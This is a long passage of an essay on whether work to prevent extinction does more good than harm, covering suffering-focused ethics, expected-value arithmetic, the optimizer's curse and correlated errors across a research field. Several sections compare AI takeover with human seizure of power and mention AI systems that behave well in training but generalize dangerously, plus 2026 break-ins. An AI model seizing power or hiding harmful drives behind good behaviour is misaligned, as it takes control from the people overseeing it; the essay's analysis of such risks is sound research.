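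Even if suffering counts several times as much as happiness, enough barely good lives can still outweigh it. To avoid this, DiGiovanni defends views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On such a view, a future where nearly everyone flourishes can still be worse than an empty one, because a civilization spread over many planets would almost certainly include some beings in agony.

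That is hard to accept as well. Someone who holds it strictly would prefer a mediocre world to a near-utopia with the tiniest chance of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni acknowledges the problem and replies that ordinary theories have a similar problem with tiny chances of enormous happiness. This is a good reason to take the suffering-focused view seriously, but little reason to be sure of it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tries to account for several moral views at once and estimates that bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness.

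DiGiovanni also has an argument for people who give suffering no extra weight. Many of them think that a good life needs several things together, such as happiness, real relationships and contact with the truth, and that a world of mindless pleasure would not be worth very much. Intense pain, however, is terrible on its own. If good is that much more complex than bad, most possible futures will contain plenty of bad and little good. The best futures could still be good enough to raise the average value of the future above zero.

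### Animals and digital minds

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also projected today's world onto other planets, and the result depended on how they counted animals. They think human lives are good on average and factory-farmed lives probably bad. They are unsure about wild animals, but most of these are small and die soon after birth, often painfully. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

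Brauner and Grosse-Holz calculated a positive value for the future when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but a negative value when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person by the first method and a thousandth by the second, so the second gives small wild animals far more influence on the total. We can't determine by experiment which method is right, and they warn that changing other assumptions could reverse the sign again.

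Humanity might reduce wild animal suffering, either by leaving less room for wild animals on Earth or by using biotechnology to improve their lives. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest reasons for someone focused on suffering to want humanity to survive. But people might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance that they create a million Earths' worth of wildlife. On average that adds one Earth's worth, which is enough to cancel the benefit even if people ended all wild animal suffering here.

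Digital minds, if they can feel anything, could outnumber all of these animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that every sentient creature we know of evolved, and that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. The designers of digital minds need not copy that imbalance, and if they cared even a little, they would probably give their creations good lives.

DiGiovanni is less hopeful because of what people have done to animals. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, since factory farming was still to come. Digital minds would be stranger to us than animals are, so their suffering may be even easier to ignore. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on the longer history of people extending moral concern to more and more groups. Both trends were present for much of the twentieth century, and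 it is unclear which would be stronger in a digital economy.

### Deliberate cruelty

Most people would rather see others happy than miserable, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect much more deliberate kindness than deliberate cruelty. One reason to doubt this is that past societies often prized conquest and the submission of others, as *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* notes. Such values may also spread better than peaceful ones. Someone might also use cruelty strategically, for example by creating suffering minds to carry out a threat.

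The amount of cruelty matters less than how it compares with deliberate kindness. Suppose a given amount of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness, and that suffering counts w times as much. If future agents spend k times as much on creating happiness as on creating suffering, the balance is positive when

k > w.

With Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ratio of 40, happiness outweighs suffering across MacAskill's whole range of 4 to 10. With DiGiovanni's upper limit of 10, happiness still outweighs suffering over most of that range, but only breaks even at 10. If no amount of happiness can make up for agony, no ratio is high enough. The calculation leaves out suffering that people cause through indifference, which both sides think could be enormous.

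### If nobody can forecast the sign

All these arguments require some idea of what people will be like in the very distant future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions whether we have any. Philip Tetlock studied expert predictions for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The usual estimates of what is at stake in extinction assume that lives will stay good for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

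The preprint argues that someone who knows nothing about the distant future should assume that for every possible utopia there is an equally likely dystopia. V is then zero, and the main benefit of preventing extinction is saving the people alive at the time. The preprint applies this to a proposed $250 billion programme of stronger health systems, meant to cut the existential risk from pandemics by 1% of its current level. The charities GiveWell recommends save a year of life for about $100. On the original assumptions, the programme is cheaper per year of life saved than those charities in five of six estimates. If utopia and dystopia are equally likely, it is cheaper in only one of the six.

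Raising the probability of a good future to 50.1% puts the programme ahead again on four of the six. A simplified calculation shows why such a small change is enough. The author assumes that 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. If those years are either all good or all equally bad, a 50.1% chance that they are good gives an expected gain of (0.501 − 0.499) × 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹³ years. That is 50 times the 4 × 10¹¹ years that people now alive stand to lose. If far fewer people will ever live, the probability of a good future has to be much higher.

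The author concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is quite robust to uncertainty about the future's value, provided we aren't completely ignorant. But if the chance that the future is good is 49.9%, the same calculation gives preventing extinction an expected long-run loss of 2 × 10¹³ years. The case is robust only for someone who can tell a 50.1% chance from a 49.9% chance, and the evidence about forecasting suggests that nobody can.

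### Futures run by AI

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth to the other animals, perhaps for millions of years. An AI system that took over might also kill everyone, but it would probably go on to settle space. In that case, A in the formula stands for a future run by AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a passage quoted in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argue that AI safety work is worthwhile even if human survival would be bad on average. They reason that there will be a long-lasting civilization either way, and the work aims to make it a better one.

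On some views, it may not matter much whether a future civilization is human. A total utilitarian adds up welfare regardless of whose it is, and so has no reason to prefer rulers who share human tastes. The value of a civilization run by AI systems would instead depend on whether they were conscious or created other conscious beings. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* finds considerations on both sides and concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work is plausibly close to neutral.

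A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that keeping control is still better, because people could later create AI systems with whatever preferences they want. This is the option-value argument again, and it still works only if the people in control use the option well. The commenter added that anyone who shared the essay's picture of the future should campaign for humanity to hand most resources to an AI successor whose moral views people broadly accept.

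People who focus on suffering disagree about whether an AI takeover would be worse than human control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing a takeover is probably good even for the most pessimistic reader, partly because an AI might create huge numbers of digital workers without caring how they felt. DiGiovanni guesses, very tentatively, that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

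The comparison changes again if a person or small group uses AI to seize power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking this would be worse than a takeover by AI. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can watch an AI system throughout training and try to reward only good behaviour. He therefore expects the average AI system to be kinder than the average person.

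But a person or AI system that seized power would not be average. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence that an AI system's training had gone badly wrong, and that its values could be much stranger than any human's. Developers might also have given it decent values and failed only to make it accept human control. A human who took over would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. But a secure ruler with abundant resources would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

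Davidson's own main reservation is that future systems may end up with drives that lead to a future of little value if companies train them mostly on automated tasks that reward success. He wrote this in January 2025. The break-ins of summer 2026 make the worry more serious, because they are a reminder that we can't judge how an AI system would use power from its good manners in conversation.

A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled frequent discussions of which takeover would be worse at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). The commenter remembered various people there and on LessWrong concluding that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson compares AI takeover with rule by a human dictator, so even if he is right, a future in which many people share power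 could be better than either.

### Accepting some premises and doubting others

Someone who is willing to add up happiness and suffering, and who expects deliberate kindness to outweigh careless harm, should think preventing extinction is good. But it may not be the best thing to work on. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would then gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best possible future. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder, so he rates the two kinds of work as roughly equal. He also notes that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly run, so the future gained by saving it is likely to be worse than average.

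Someone who thinks that happiness can never make up for agony has little reason to work on preventing extinction for its own sake. That view doesn't imply that they should try to cause extinction, and DiGiovanni argues strongly against trying, because it would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people with other values, and risk disasters that left the survivors worse off. He recommends working on s-risks or on the quality of the future, although some people who work on s-risks now doubt that they can tell which actions reduce them.

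The case for work on AI depends less on whether the future will be good, as long as one has a view about whether humans or AI would run it better. A pessimist about humanity can support alignment because they expect AI to be worse. An optimist about humanity who expects AI to be just as good loses most of the long-run reason for alignment. Both this optimist and someone who cannot judge the distant future at all still have a reason to support it, because a takeover might kill everyone alive.

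## What a near-even bet is worth

Someone who has weighed all these arguments may still end up close to even odds, as Karnofsky did. Whether the work is worth doing then depends on how much is at stake and how often the work has any effect. Figures below without a named source are illustrations, not estimates of any real project.

Let q now be the probability that an action has any effect at all (not, as before, the probability that it does harm). Let p be the probability that the effect is good if there is one. Suppose a good effect is worth +S and a bad one −S. The action then helps with probability qp and harms with probability q(1 − p), so the earlier formula becomes

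expected value = qpS − q(1 − p)S = q(2p − 1)S.

If the action is certain to have an effect (q = 1) and p = 0.51, it is worth 0.02S, because the 49% chance of losing S cancels most of the 51% chance of gaining S. For a risk-neutral person, this bet is worth the same as a 2% chance of gaining S with no chance of losing anything.

Wiblin thinks nearly all of this work will turn out not to matter, which means q is small. If q is 0.01, the same bet is worth 0.0002S. A small q shrinks the expected benefit of a good bet and the expected harm of a bad one in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether a bet is good or bad.

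### How large the stakes must be

Compare this with a small project whose effect has size 1 and a 90% chance of being good. It is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If both projects are certain to have some effect, the large one is the better bet when (2p − 1)S is greater than 0.8.

| Chance that the large project's effect is good | Value of the large project | Size of S needed to beat the small project |
|---|---|---|
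| 60% | 0.2S | above 4 |
| 51% | 0.02S | above 40 |
| 50.1% | 0.002S | above 400 |
| 50.01% | 0.0002S | above 4,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no size is enough |

If the large project has only a 1% chance of having any effect, its stakes must be a hundred times as large. With a 51% chance that the effect is good, that means stakes of 4,000.

People who work on existential risk often believe the stakes are far larger than that. If S is a million, the large project is the better choice at any p above 50.00004%, so odds barely above even are enough. But at 49.9% the same project is worth −2,000. As with the pandemic programme, the choice depends on a difference that nobody can detect. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, with 50% inside it, can't use the formula to decide.

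The large project's stakes may also be less than a million times those of the small one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* compares an intervention that seems to spare a billion beings from suffering with one that seems to spare a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that the second one also somehow affects a billion, its expected impact is about 100 million, a tenth of the first one's. The gap would still be tenfold if the first intervention affected 10⁵⁰ beings and the second had a 10% chance of doing the same.

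Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, reaches a similar conclusion by counting side effects. In an essay on how much charities differ, he imagines one charity that does 1,000 times as much good as another on its main measure. After he adds three side effects for each, the totals are 1,030 and 7, and the ratio falls to 147. He suspects that many charities differ by at most about 10 to 100 times in expected value, and that some have negative value.

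These arguments narrow the gap between the two projects by counting the small project's distant effects too, but the sign of those effects is also uncertain. Suppose the small project has a 10% chance of an additional effect of size S, with 51/49 odds that it is good. Its value becomes 0.8 + 0.002S. The large project, at 0.02S, is still worth more once S is above about 44, though never more than ten times as much. If the odds are 49/51 instead, the small project is worth 0.8 − 0.002S, which is negative once S is above 400. So once distant effects are counted, the small project may no longer have the reliable sign that made it attractive.

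A ratio can also be very large because one of the projects is worth almost nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a project with an unclear sign may have an expected impact near zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a huge ratio. A project worth 0.8 is 8,000 times as good as one worth 0.0001, but choosing it over the other gains less than 0.8.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI is probably the cause where work does the most good. He doesn't think it beats other causes by "orders and orders of magnitude", because uncertainty about the sign is such a problem.

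### Unequal gains and losses

The formula assumes that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. The earlier 51/49 project was a bad bet because the harm was ten times the gain, but when the odds are near even, a much smaller difference is enough to make a bet bad. A 51% chance of gaining 100 and a 49% chance of losing 110 is worth 51 − 53.9, or −2.9.

A bet is worth taking if the loss divided by the gain is less than p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the gain. At 90% the loss can be up to nine times the gain, and at 60% one and a half times. At 51% the bet is a bad one if the loss is just over 4% larger than the gain. Someone who has settled on 51/49 after long thought would therefore still need to know the relative sizes of the gain and the loss to within a few per cent.

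For some kinds of harm, it is fair to assume that the possible gain and loss are equal. If a safety team draws people away from a method that would have worked, the loss is about as large as the gain would have been had the team succeeded. The assumption is poor if the harm is suffering and suffering counts for more than happiness. With MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10 for suffering, a project that might create either happiness or an equal amount of suffering would need at least an 80% to 91% chance of creating happiness to be worth it. Most ways safety work can backfire make a catastrophe somewhat more likely without adding a new kind of harm, so this higher threshold doesn't apply to them.

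### Long chains of cause and effect

Many projects can improve the distant future only through a series of steps, some of which could have the opposite of the intended effect. A campaign for a law to slow down AI development, for example, might make the law more likely, or provoke a backlash that makes it less likely. The law might slow development, or move it to places with no such law. Slower development might give people time to prepare, or let careless developers take the lead.

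Suppose the three steps work as intended with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise have the opposite effect. The first two give the intended result if both work or both reverse, since two reversals cancel out, and the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. With the third step, the probability of the intended result is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548, or about 55%.

There is a shorter way to get the same answer. If the steps are independent, their (2p − 1) factors multiply:

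0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, and (1 + 0.096)/2 = 0.548.

Every factor is less than 1 in size unless its step is certain, so each uncertain step moves the overall odds closer to even. Ten steps at 90% each give 55%. A single step at exactly 50% makes the whole chain 50/50, however reliable the others are. This could explain why people with good reasons for each part of a plan still have weak odds for the plan as a whole.

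The multiplication rule depends on several assumptions that often fail. One is that each step either works or reverses the effect, but a failed step often just does nothing, as when parliament ignores a campaign. If all three steps could fail only in this way, the campaign would have a 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 39% chance of helping and no chance of doing harm. It would be worth 0.392S, about four times the 0.096S it is worth when failures reverse the effect. Anyone judging a real plan should therefore ask whether failure at each step would stop the effect or reverse it.

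The steps may not be independent either. Suppose a plan has two steps that each reverse 30% of the time. If they reverse independently, the plan has a 58% chance of the intended result. If they always reverse together, the reversals cancel and the plan always works. If they never reverse together, there is a 60% chance that exactly one does, so the plan is more likely to do harm than good.

The number of steps also depends partly on how someone describes the plan. Splitting one step into two shouldn't change the overall odds, so the new steps have to be more reliable than the original. A 70% step is equivalent to two steps of about 82% each. Someone who splits a plan into ten small steps and gives each one 70% out of habit will get 50.005%, and most of that uncertainty will come from how they divided the plan.

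Most actions also affect the future by more than one route. A bed net may have unpredictable effects on the next thousand years, but it also protects a child this year through very few steps. The effects of different routes add together, so a long, doubtful route doesn't cancel a short, reliable one unless its stakes are much larger.

### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Karnofsky thinks people overrate their own projects. Wishful thinking could explain this, but unbiased people would do the same if they chose their projects by comparing estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and overestimation is usually part of the reason.

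In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. More options give more chances for a large error, so the average disappointment rises to about 1.5 with ten equally good options and about 2 with thirty.

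The disappointment is smaller if some options are truly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, correcting the 0.22 they had published after an error in their simulation. In that case the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, so picking it is still sensible, but it would be a mistake to believe its estimate.

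The same effect can make a project look favourable when its true odds are even. If ten research projects each have exactly even odds of doing good, and a careful person's estimates of those odds are typically off by three percentage points, the highest of the ten estimates will be 54.6% on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) uses a simple model to show that even moderate uncertainty can lead people to greatly overestimate the best-looking charitable opportunity. Real estimates are usually biased as well, which can widen the gap between estimate and result.

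Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine new evidence with what one already had reason to believe. In the simplest version, you start from the average value of projects of that kind and move only part of the way towards the estimate:

adjusted value = average + w × (estimate − average).

Here w is a number between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when the estimate is less reliable. To calculate it, divide the variance of projects' true values by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

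Suppose projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A speculative project has an estimated value of 10, with a typical error of 10. Its w is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so its adjusted value is 2. A well-studied project has an estimated value of 4, with a typical error of 1. Its w is 25/(25 + 1), or about 0.96, so its adjusted value is about 3.8. The adjustment lowers the speculative project's estimated value from 2.5 times that of the well-studied project to about half.

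The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two projects, but it can turn a positive estimate negative only if we believe that such projects do harm on average. If the average in this example were −5, the speculative project's adjusted value would be −5 + 0.2 × 15, or −2. The optimizer's curse is therefore a good reason to expect less from a project that looks excellent, but it does little to show that the project does harm.

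GiveWell (2011) argued against relying only on rough estimates of expected value without favouring the better-grounded ones. It recommended Bayesian adjustments but warned that they are usually very hard to put into a formula. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of options to estimate how much they really differ. This method works best when people can compare past estimates with what happened. Nobody has such a record for effects on the distant future, so the group's average and spread are themselves guesses.

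The curse is also weaker for people who didn't choose their work by comparing estimates. Someone who took a safety job because a friend offered it, or because it suited their skills, has selected less strongly for error. Choosing between projects also doesn't select for a mistake that affects them all equally. If every estimate in AI safety is too high because of one false assumption about AI, the error biases the comparison between AI safety and other causes.

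### Learning the sign before acting

A near-even bet is worth much more to someone who can find out how it will turn out before taking it. Take the 51/49 project again, with q = 1. Acting at once is worth 0.02S. Someone who could learn the sign first would go ahead in the 51% of cases where the project is good and do nothing in the other 49%. That is worth 0.51S, so the information is worth up to

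0.51S − 0.02S = 0.49S.

This is the harm they would avoid, and it makes the answer over 24 times as valuable as doing the project without knowing whether it helps or harms. If they could also do the reverse of the project when it turned out to be harmful, for example by slowing down a technology they had planned to speed up, they would gain S either way, and the information would be worth 0.98S.

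A study can be useful even if its answer is uncertain. Suppose it gets the sign right 60% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, and the person acts only if the result is favourable. The person then carries out a good project in 0.51 × 0.6 = 30.6% of cases and a bad one in 0.49 × 0.4 = 19.6%. The expected value is 0.11S, more than five times the 0.02S from acting at once.

But a study that is right 51% of the time or less is worth nothing here, because a negative result would never push the odds below even and the person would go ahead regardless. Research into the sign therefore has to be more reliable than the judgement it is meant to correct. That is easy for most practical questions but may be hard for questions about the next billion years.

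### Crucial considerations

Nick Bostrom discussed this kind of research in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in July 2014. He defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. He compared discovering one to a hiker carefully working out the best route and then noticing that the compass needle has come loose, a problem that more careful map reading can't fix.

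Sometimes a new crucial consideration reverses the conclusion drawn from the last one. Bostrom called a sequence of such reversals a deliberation ladder. His main example was whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The first step favors funding because nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy. The second opposes it because terrorists could use the technology to build new weapons. The third favors it again, since somebody will develop nanotechnology anyway and responsible people should get there first. The fourth opposes it because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.

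Serious preparation may begin only after a big project does, and an early project would take longer and leave more time to prepare, which is a reason to start as soon as possible. On the other hand, it might be safer to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, since it could help to control nanotechnology, and that is a reason to oppose the funding. But opposing it could alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters most. The advice has now changed direction six times, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that it wouldn't change again.

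Tomasik (2013) describes the same experience with seat belts in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*. Seat belts save lives, but the people they save eat chickens and fish, which suffer. On the other hand, safer cars encourage driving and so more parking lots, which leave less land for wild animals to live short, painful lives on. But more driving also worsens climate change, which could make the world less stable and future cooperation harder. When he was younger, Tomasik assumed that the effects he couldn't see would cancel out, but that assumption gives a different answer depending on where he stops counting effects.

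The arithmetic for chains applies here too. Suppose someone's verdict is right given the considerations they have found, but three more remain undiscovered, each with a 30% chance of reversing it. The chance that the verdict is still right after all three are counted is (1 + 0.4³)/2, or about 53%. *A summary of Tomasik’s Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* reports that Tomasik explored several ways to model such undiscovered considerations. The calculation is hard to apply because nobody knows how many there are.

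A long list of arguments on both sides doesn't by itself make the odds near even, though. An expected-value calculation adds each new consideration to the earlier ones. If the first is worth +100 and the next three are worth −60, +30 and −15, the running total goes from 100 to 40, 70 and 55, and stays positive. The sign keeps changing only if each new consideration outweighs the total so far. This happens in the seat-belt case because Tomasik keeps widening the scope, from car passengers to farmed animals, then wild animals, then the whole future.

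Bostrom suggests that people meet fewer of these reversals when they pursue ordinary goals such as health and a happy family, because billions of people have already pursued them and learned from the results. A utilitarian, by contrast, cares mostly about a future that nobody has experienced. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse, because the main effect of a more efficient department could be to hasten dangerous AI.

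### What to learn, and when to stop

Bostrom's advice is close to what one would conclude from considering the value of information. He says to avoid acting hastily, especially irreversibly, and to invest in analysis that might find the missing considerations. He also recommends changing one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to justify, since another may soon appear. This resembles the Bayesian adjustment, applied to arguments instead of projects.

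Bostrom would begin with a few broad quantities, much like the signposts in Wiblin's later lecture, and ask whether we want more or less of each. A good quantity is concrete enough for people to see whether a given action increases it, and it is fairly clear whether we want more or less of it. "Expected value" is not concrete enough, and it is unclear whether we should want more or less of "the number of people in this room". Bostrom tentatively favored more international peace and faster progress on controlling AI, as Wiblin did, and also slower progress in computer hardware. Like Wiblin, he found it very difficult to tell whether economic growth is good or bad. Answering such questions would be especially valuable because many projects affect the same few quantities, so one piece of research could improve thousands of decisions.

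Some of Bostrom's guesses look less secure now. He thought growth in the effective altruism movement looked robustly good, but Schmied's list of possible harms includes the role of AI safety activity in founding the leading AI companies. Bostrom also wanted the first team to develop advanced AI to have a lead of many years, so that it could slow down and add safety measures. People who worry about a small group seizing power have a strong reason to oppose such a lead. Neither objection proves him wrong, but both are reasons to doubt that an answer to this kind of question will last.

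It may also be impossible to learn the sign. Suppose research has only a 1% chance of revealing it, and otherwise the researcher learns nothing. The research is worth 0.01 × 0.49S, or about 0.005S, which is a quarter of the value of acting. It is still worth doing if it takes few resources, but acting at once is better if there is more than about a 20% risk that the opportunity will disappear in the meantime.

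Even when the research works, doing it first can achieve less than starting on the project at once. Someone with ten working years, each worth 0.02 if they start on the project now, would achieve 0.2 in total. If they first spend five years on the study that is right 60% of the time, the remaining five years are worth 0.11 each, or 0.55 in total. But if the technology they hope to influence arrives after six years, starting at once gives 0.12 and studying first gives 0.11. If it arrives after five, studying first leaves no time for the project.

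The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more encouraging example, in which someone with ten years spends eight of them looking for a project ten times as good as the one they would otherwise have done. Two years on the better project would then achieve twice as much as ten years on the original one. This assumes that the search succeeds and that the last two years are as good a time to act as the first two.

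Tomasik thinks that when an action is about as likely to harm as to help, exploring further is usually the best way to improve one's prospects, though he adds that people can explore too much. He also favours work that seems useful on many views of the future, such as promoting cooperation and philosophical reflection. He imagines an altruist in 1800, who could hardly have guessed which problems would matter two centuries later but might have seen the value of peace and good institutions. That altruist could have waited, because nothing irreversible was about to happen. People who expect advanced AI within a few years can't wait, so they have to learn some things by doing the work, in small steps they can still reverse.

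## From one person's odds to a whole field's

The calculations so far have mostly concerned one person choosing one project. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked about everyone's projects combined. He imagined doubling the number of people in every area, such as interpretability and governance, and thought a 51% chance of helping was "a bit harsh". Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be better than that, because "when you increase your sample size, your noise goes down". But he warned that someone who set out to double the field might do it in a way that backfired.

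### How small edges add up

Suppose a field consists of 10,000 independent projects, each with a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average, 5,100 projects help and 4,900 do harm, so the expected total is +200. Luck typically moves the total up or down by about √10,000, or 100. The total is negative only if bad luck lowers it by more than 200, which happens about 2% of the time. The field therefore has about a 98% chance of doing good overall, even though each project has only a 51% chance.

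The Marquis de Condorcet published a similar result about voters in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. If the voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

A bigger field makes the overall benefit more reliable, but the expected benefit of each project is still 0.02 units.

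The 98% figure also depends on all 10,000 projects mattering equally. If only 1% of them have any effect, the total depends on about 100 projects and is positive 56% of the time, negative 40% and zero 4%. If every project has an effect but 100 of them each matter a hundred times as much as each of the rest, the field's chance of doing good is about 65%.

Newcomers may also choose worse projects than the people already in the field. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that adding less competent voters can make a group less likely to be right. If the 10,000 new projects that double the field have even odds, the expected total stays at 200, but luck matters more, so the chance of a positive total falls from 98% to 92%. If they have 49/51 odds, the expected total falls to zero.

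### What makes projects go wrong together

Two people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such common causes, including shared evidence, concepts and methods. These causes usually make people right or wrong together, so their errors no longer cancel.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two projects' signs go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent bets a group of N correlated ones is equivalent to:

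effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 projects are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and no field can be equivalent to more than 100. The table applies the formula to projects with 51/49 odds.

| Correlation between projects | Effective number out of 10,000 | Chance that the total is positive | Chance with 20,000 projects |
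|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% | 52.5% |

So even a slight correlation removes most of the advantage of numbers, and doubling the field then does almost nothing to improve its odds.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a way to picture a correlation as small as 0.01. It uses a standard model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise decides alone. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of the chance of copying. For projects, a correlation of 0.01 therefore means that each one follows the same shared source 10% of the time.

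With a single source like this, the field's odds of doing good are even lower than the table's 58%, which assumes many small shared influences. If the source is right, each project has a 55.9% chance of helping, and 10,000 of them almost certainly do good in total. If it is wrong, each has a 45.9% chance, and together they almost certainly do harm. The source is right 51% of the time, so the field's odds are 51%, no better than one project's.

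Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a mistaken leader will mislead the majority of a very large group unless each member's chance of copying the leader stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each member's chance of being right. That limit is about 17% if p is 0.6 but only 2% if p is 0.51, so a group whose members have a very slight edge can tolerate very little copying.

Karnofsky's reply to Wiblin therefore depends on why his odds are so close to even. Some of his reasons, such as the chance that a researcher annoys the wrong official, apply to one project at a time. Over thousands of projects, such accidents mostly cancel out. But he also doubts whether humans should stay in control of AI forever, and whether we understand at all what would be good. If the field is wrong about those questions, it is wrong about nearly every project at once, and the errors don't cancel out.

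For example, suppose each project has 60/40 odds if the field's basic picture is correct, but there is a 45% chance that the field has overlooked a crucial consideration that reverses the sign of everything it does. Each project's overall odds are then 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 51%. The field's odds are about 55%, and adding more projects will not improve them, because only research into the overlooked consideration could.

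Sharing a funder can also lead projects to make the same mistakes. A foundation that funds half of a field's projects applies one set of judgements to all of them, and applicants may adopt those judgements to win grants. Karnofsky said it was getting worse for one or a few very large funders to cover everything in AI. His reasons were the funders' reputations and conflicts of interest, including Open Philanthropy's connection to Anthropic through him, but correlated mistakes are another reason to want more funders.

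He also mentioned anticorrelation, which means that one project tends to help when another does harm. For example, one group might campaign to concentrate control over AI while another campaigns to spread it. If each has a 51% chance of doing good and they never both do harm, they both do good 2% of the time and cancel out the other 98% of the time. The expected value is the same as for two independent projects, but the pair can't do harm overall.

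In these examples, diversity makes the total more predictable without raising its expected value. It can also raise the expected value when projects serve as backups for one another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where disaster strikes only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

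Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. In their ratings, RLHF and two other methods that rely on the same kind of training shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system behaved well in training but generalized dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the existing ones, even if it is less reliable on its own. Their ratings, which they call exploratory, cover only whether a technique would fail to protect. Such a failure would cause harm only if something else also happened, such as people trusting the technique and taking more risks because of it.

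### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions affect everyone but can be taken by one person, such as publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus. If everyone who could publish decides alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

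In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone wants to do good and nobody is biased. Each of N actors estimates the value of a step, with some random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the step is harmful, and let p now be the probability that any one actor wrongly judges it to be good. The probability that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten actors and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

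Doubling the number of actors to twenty raises the figure to 88%, so a larger field makes steps of this kind more dangerous. The risk is also higher because the actors make mistakes independently. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance would be only 10%. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it, much as in the optimizer's curse.

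The bias reverses when any one actor can block a step. If a good treaty needs ten signatures and each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, the treaty fails 65% of the time.

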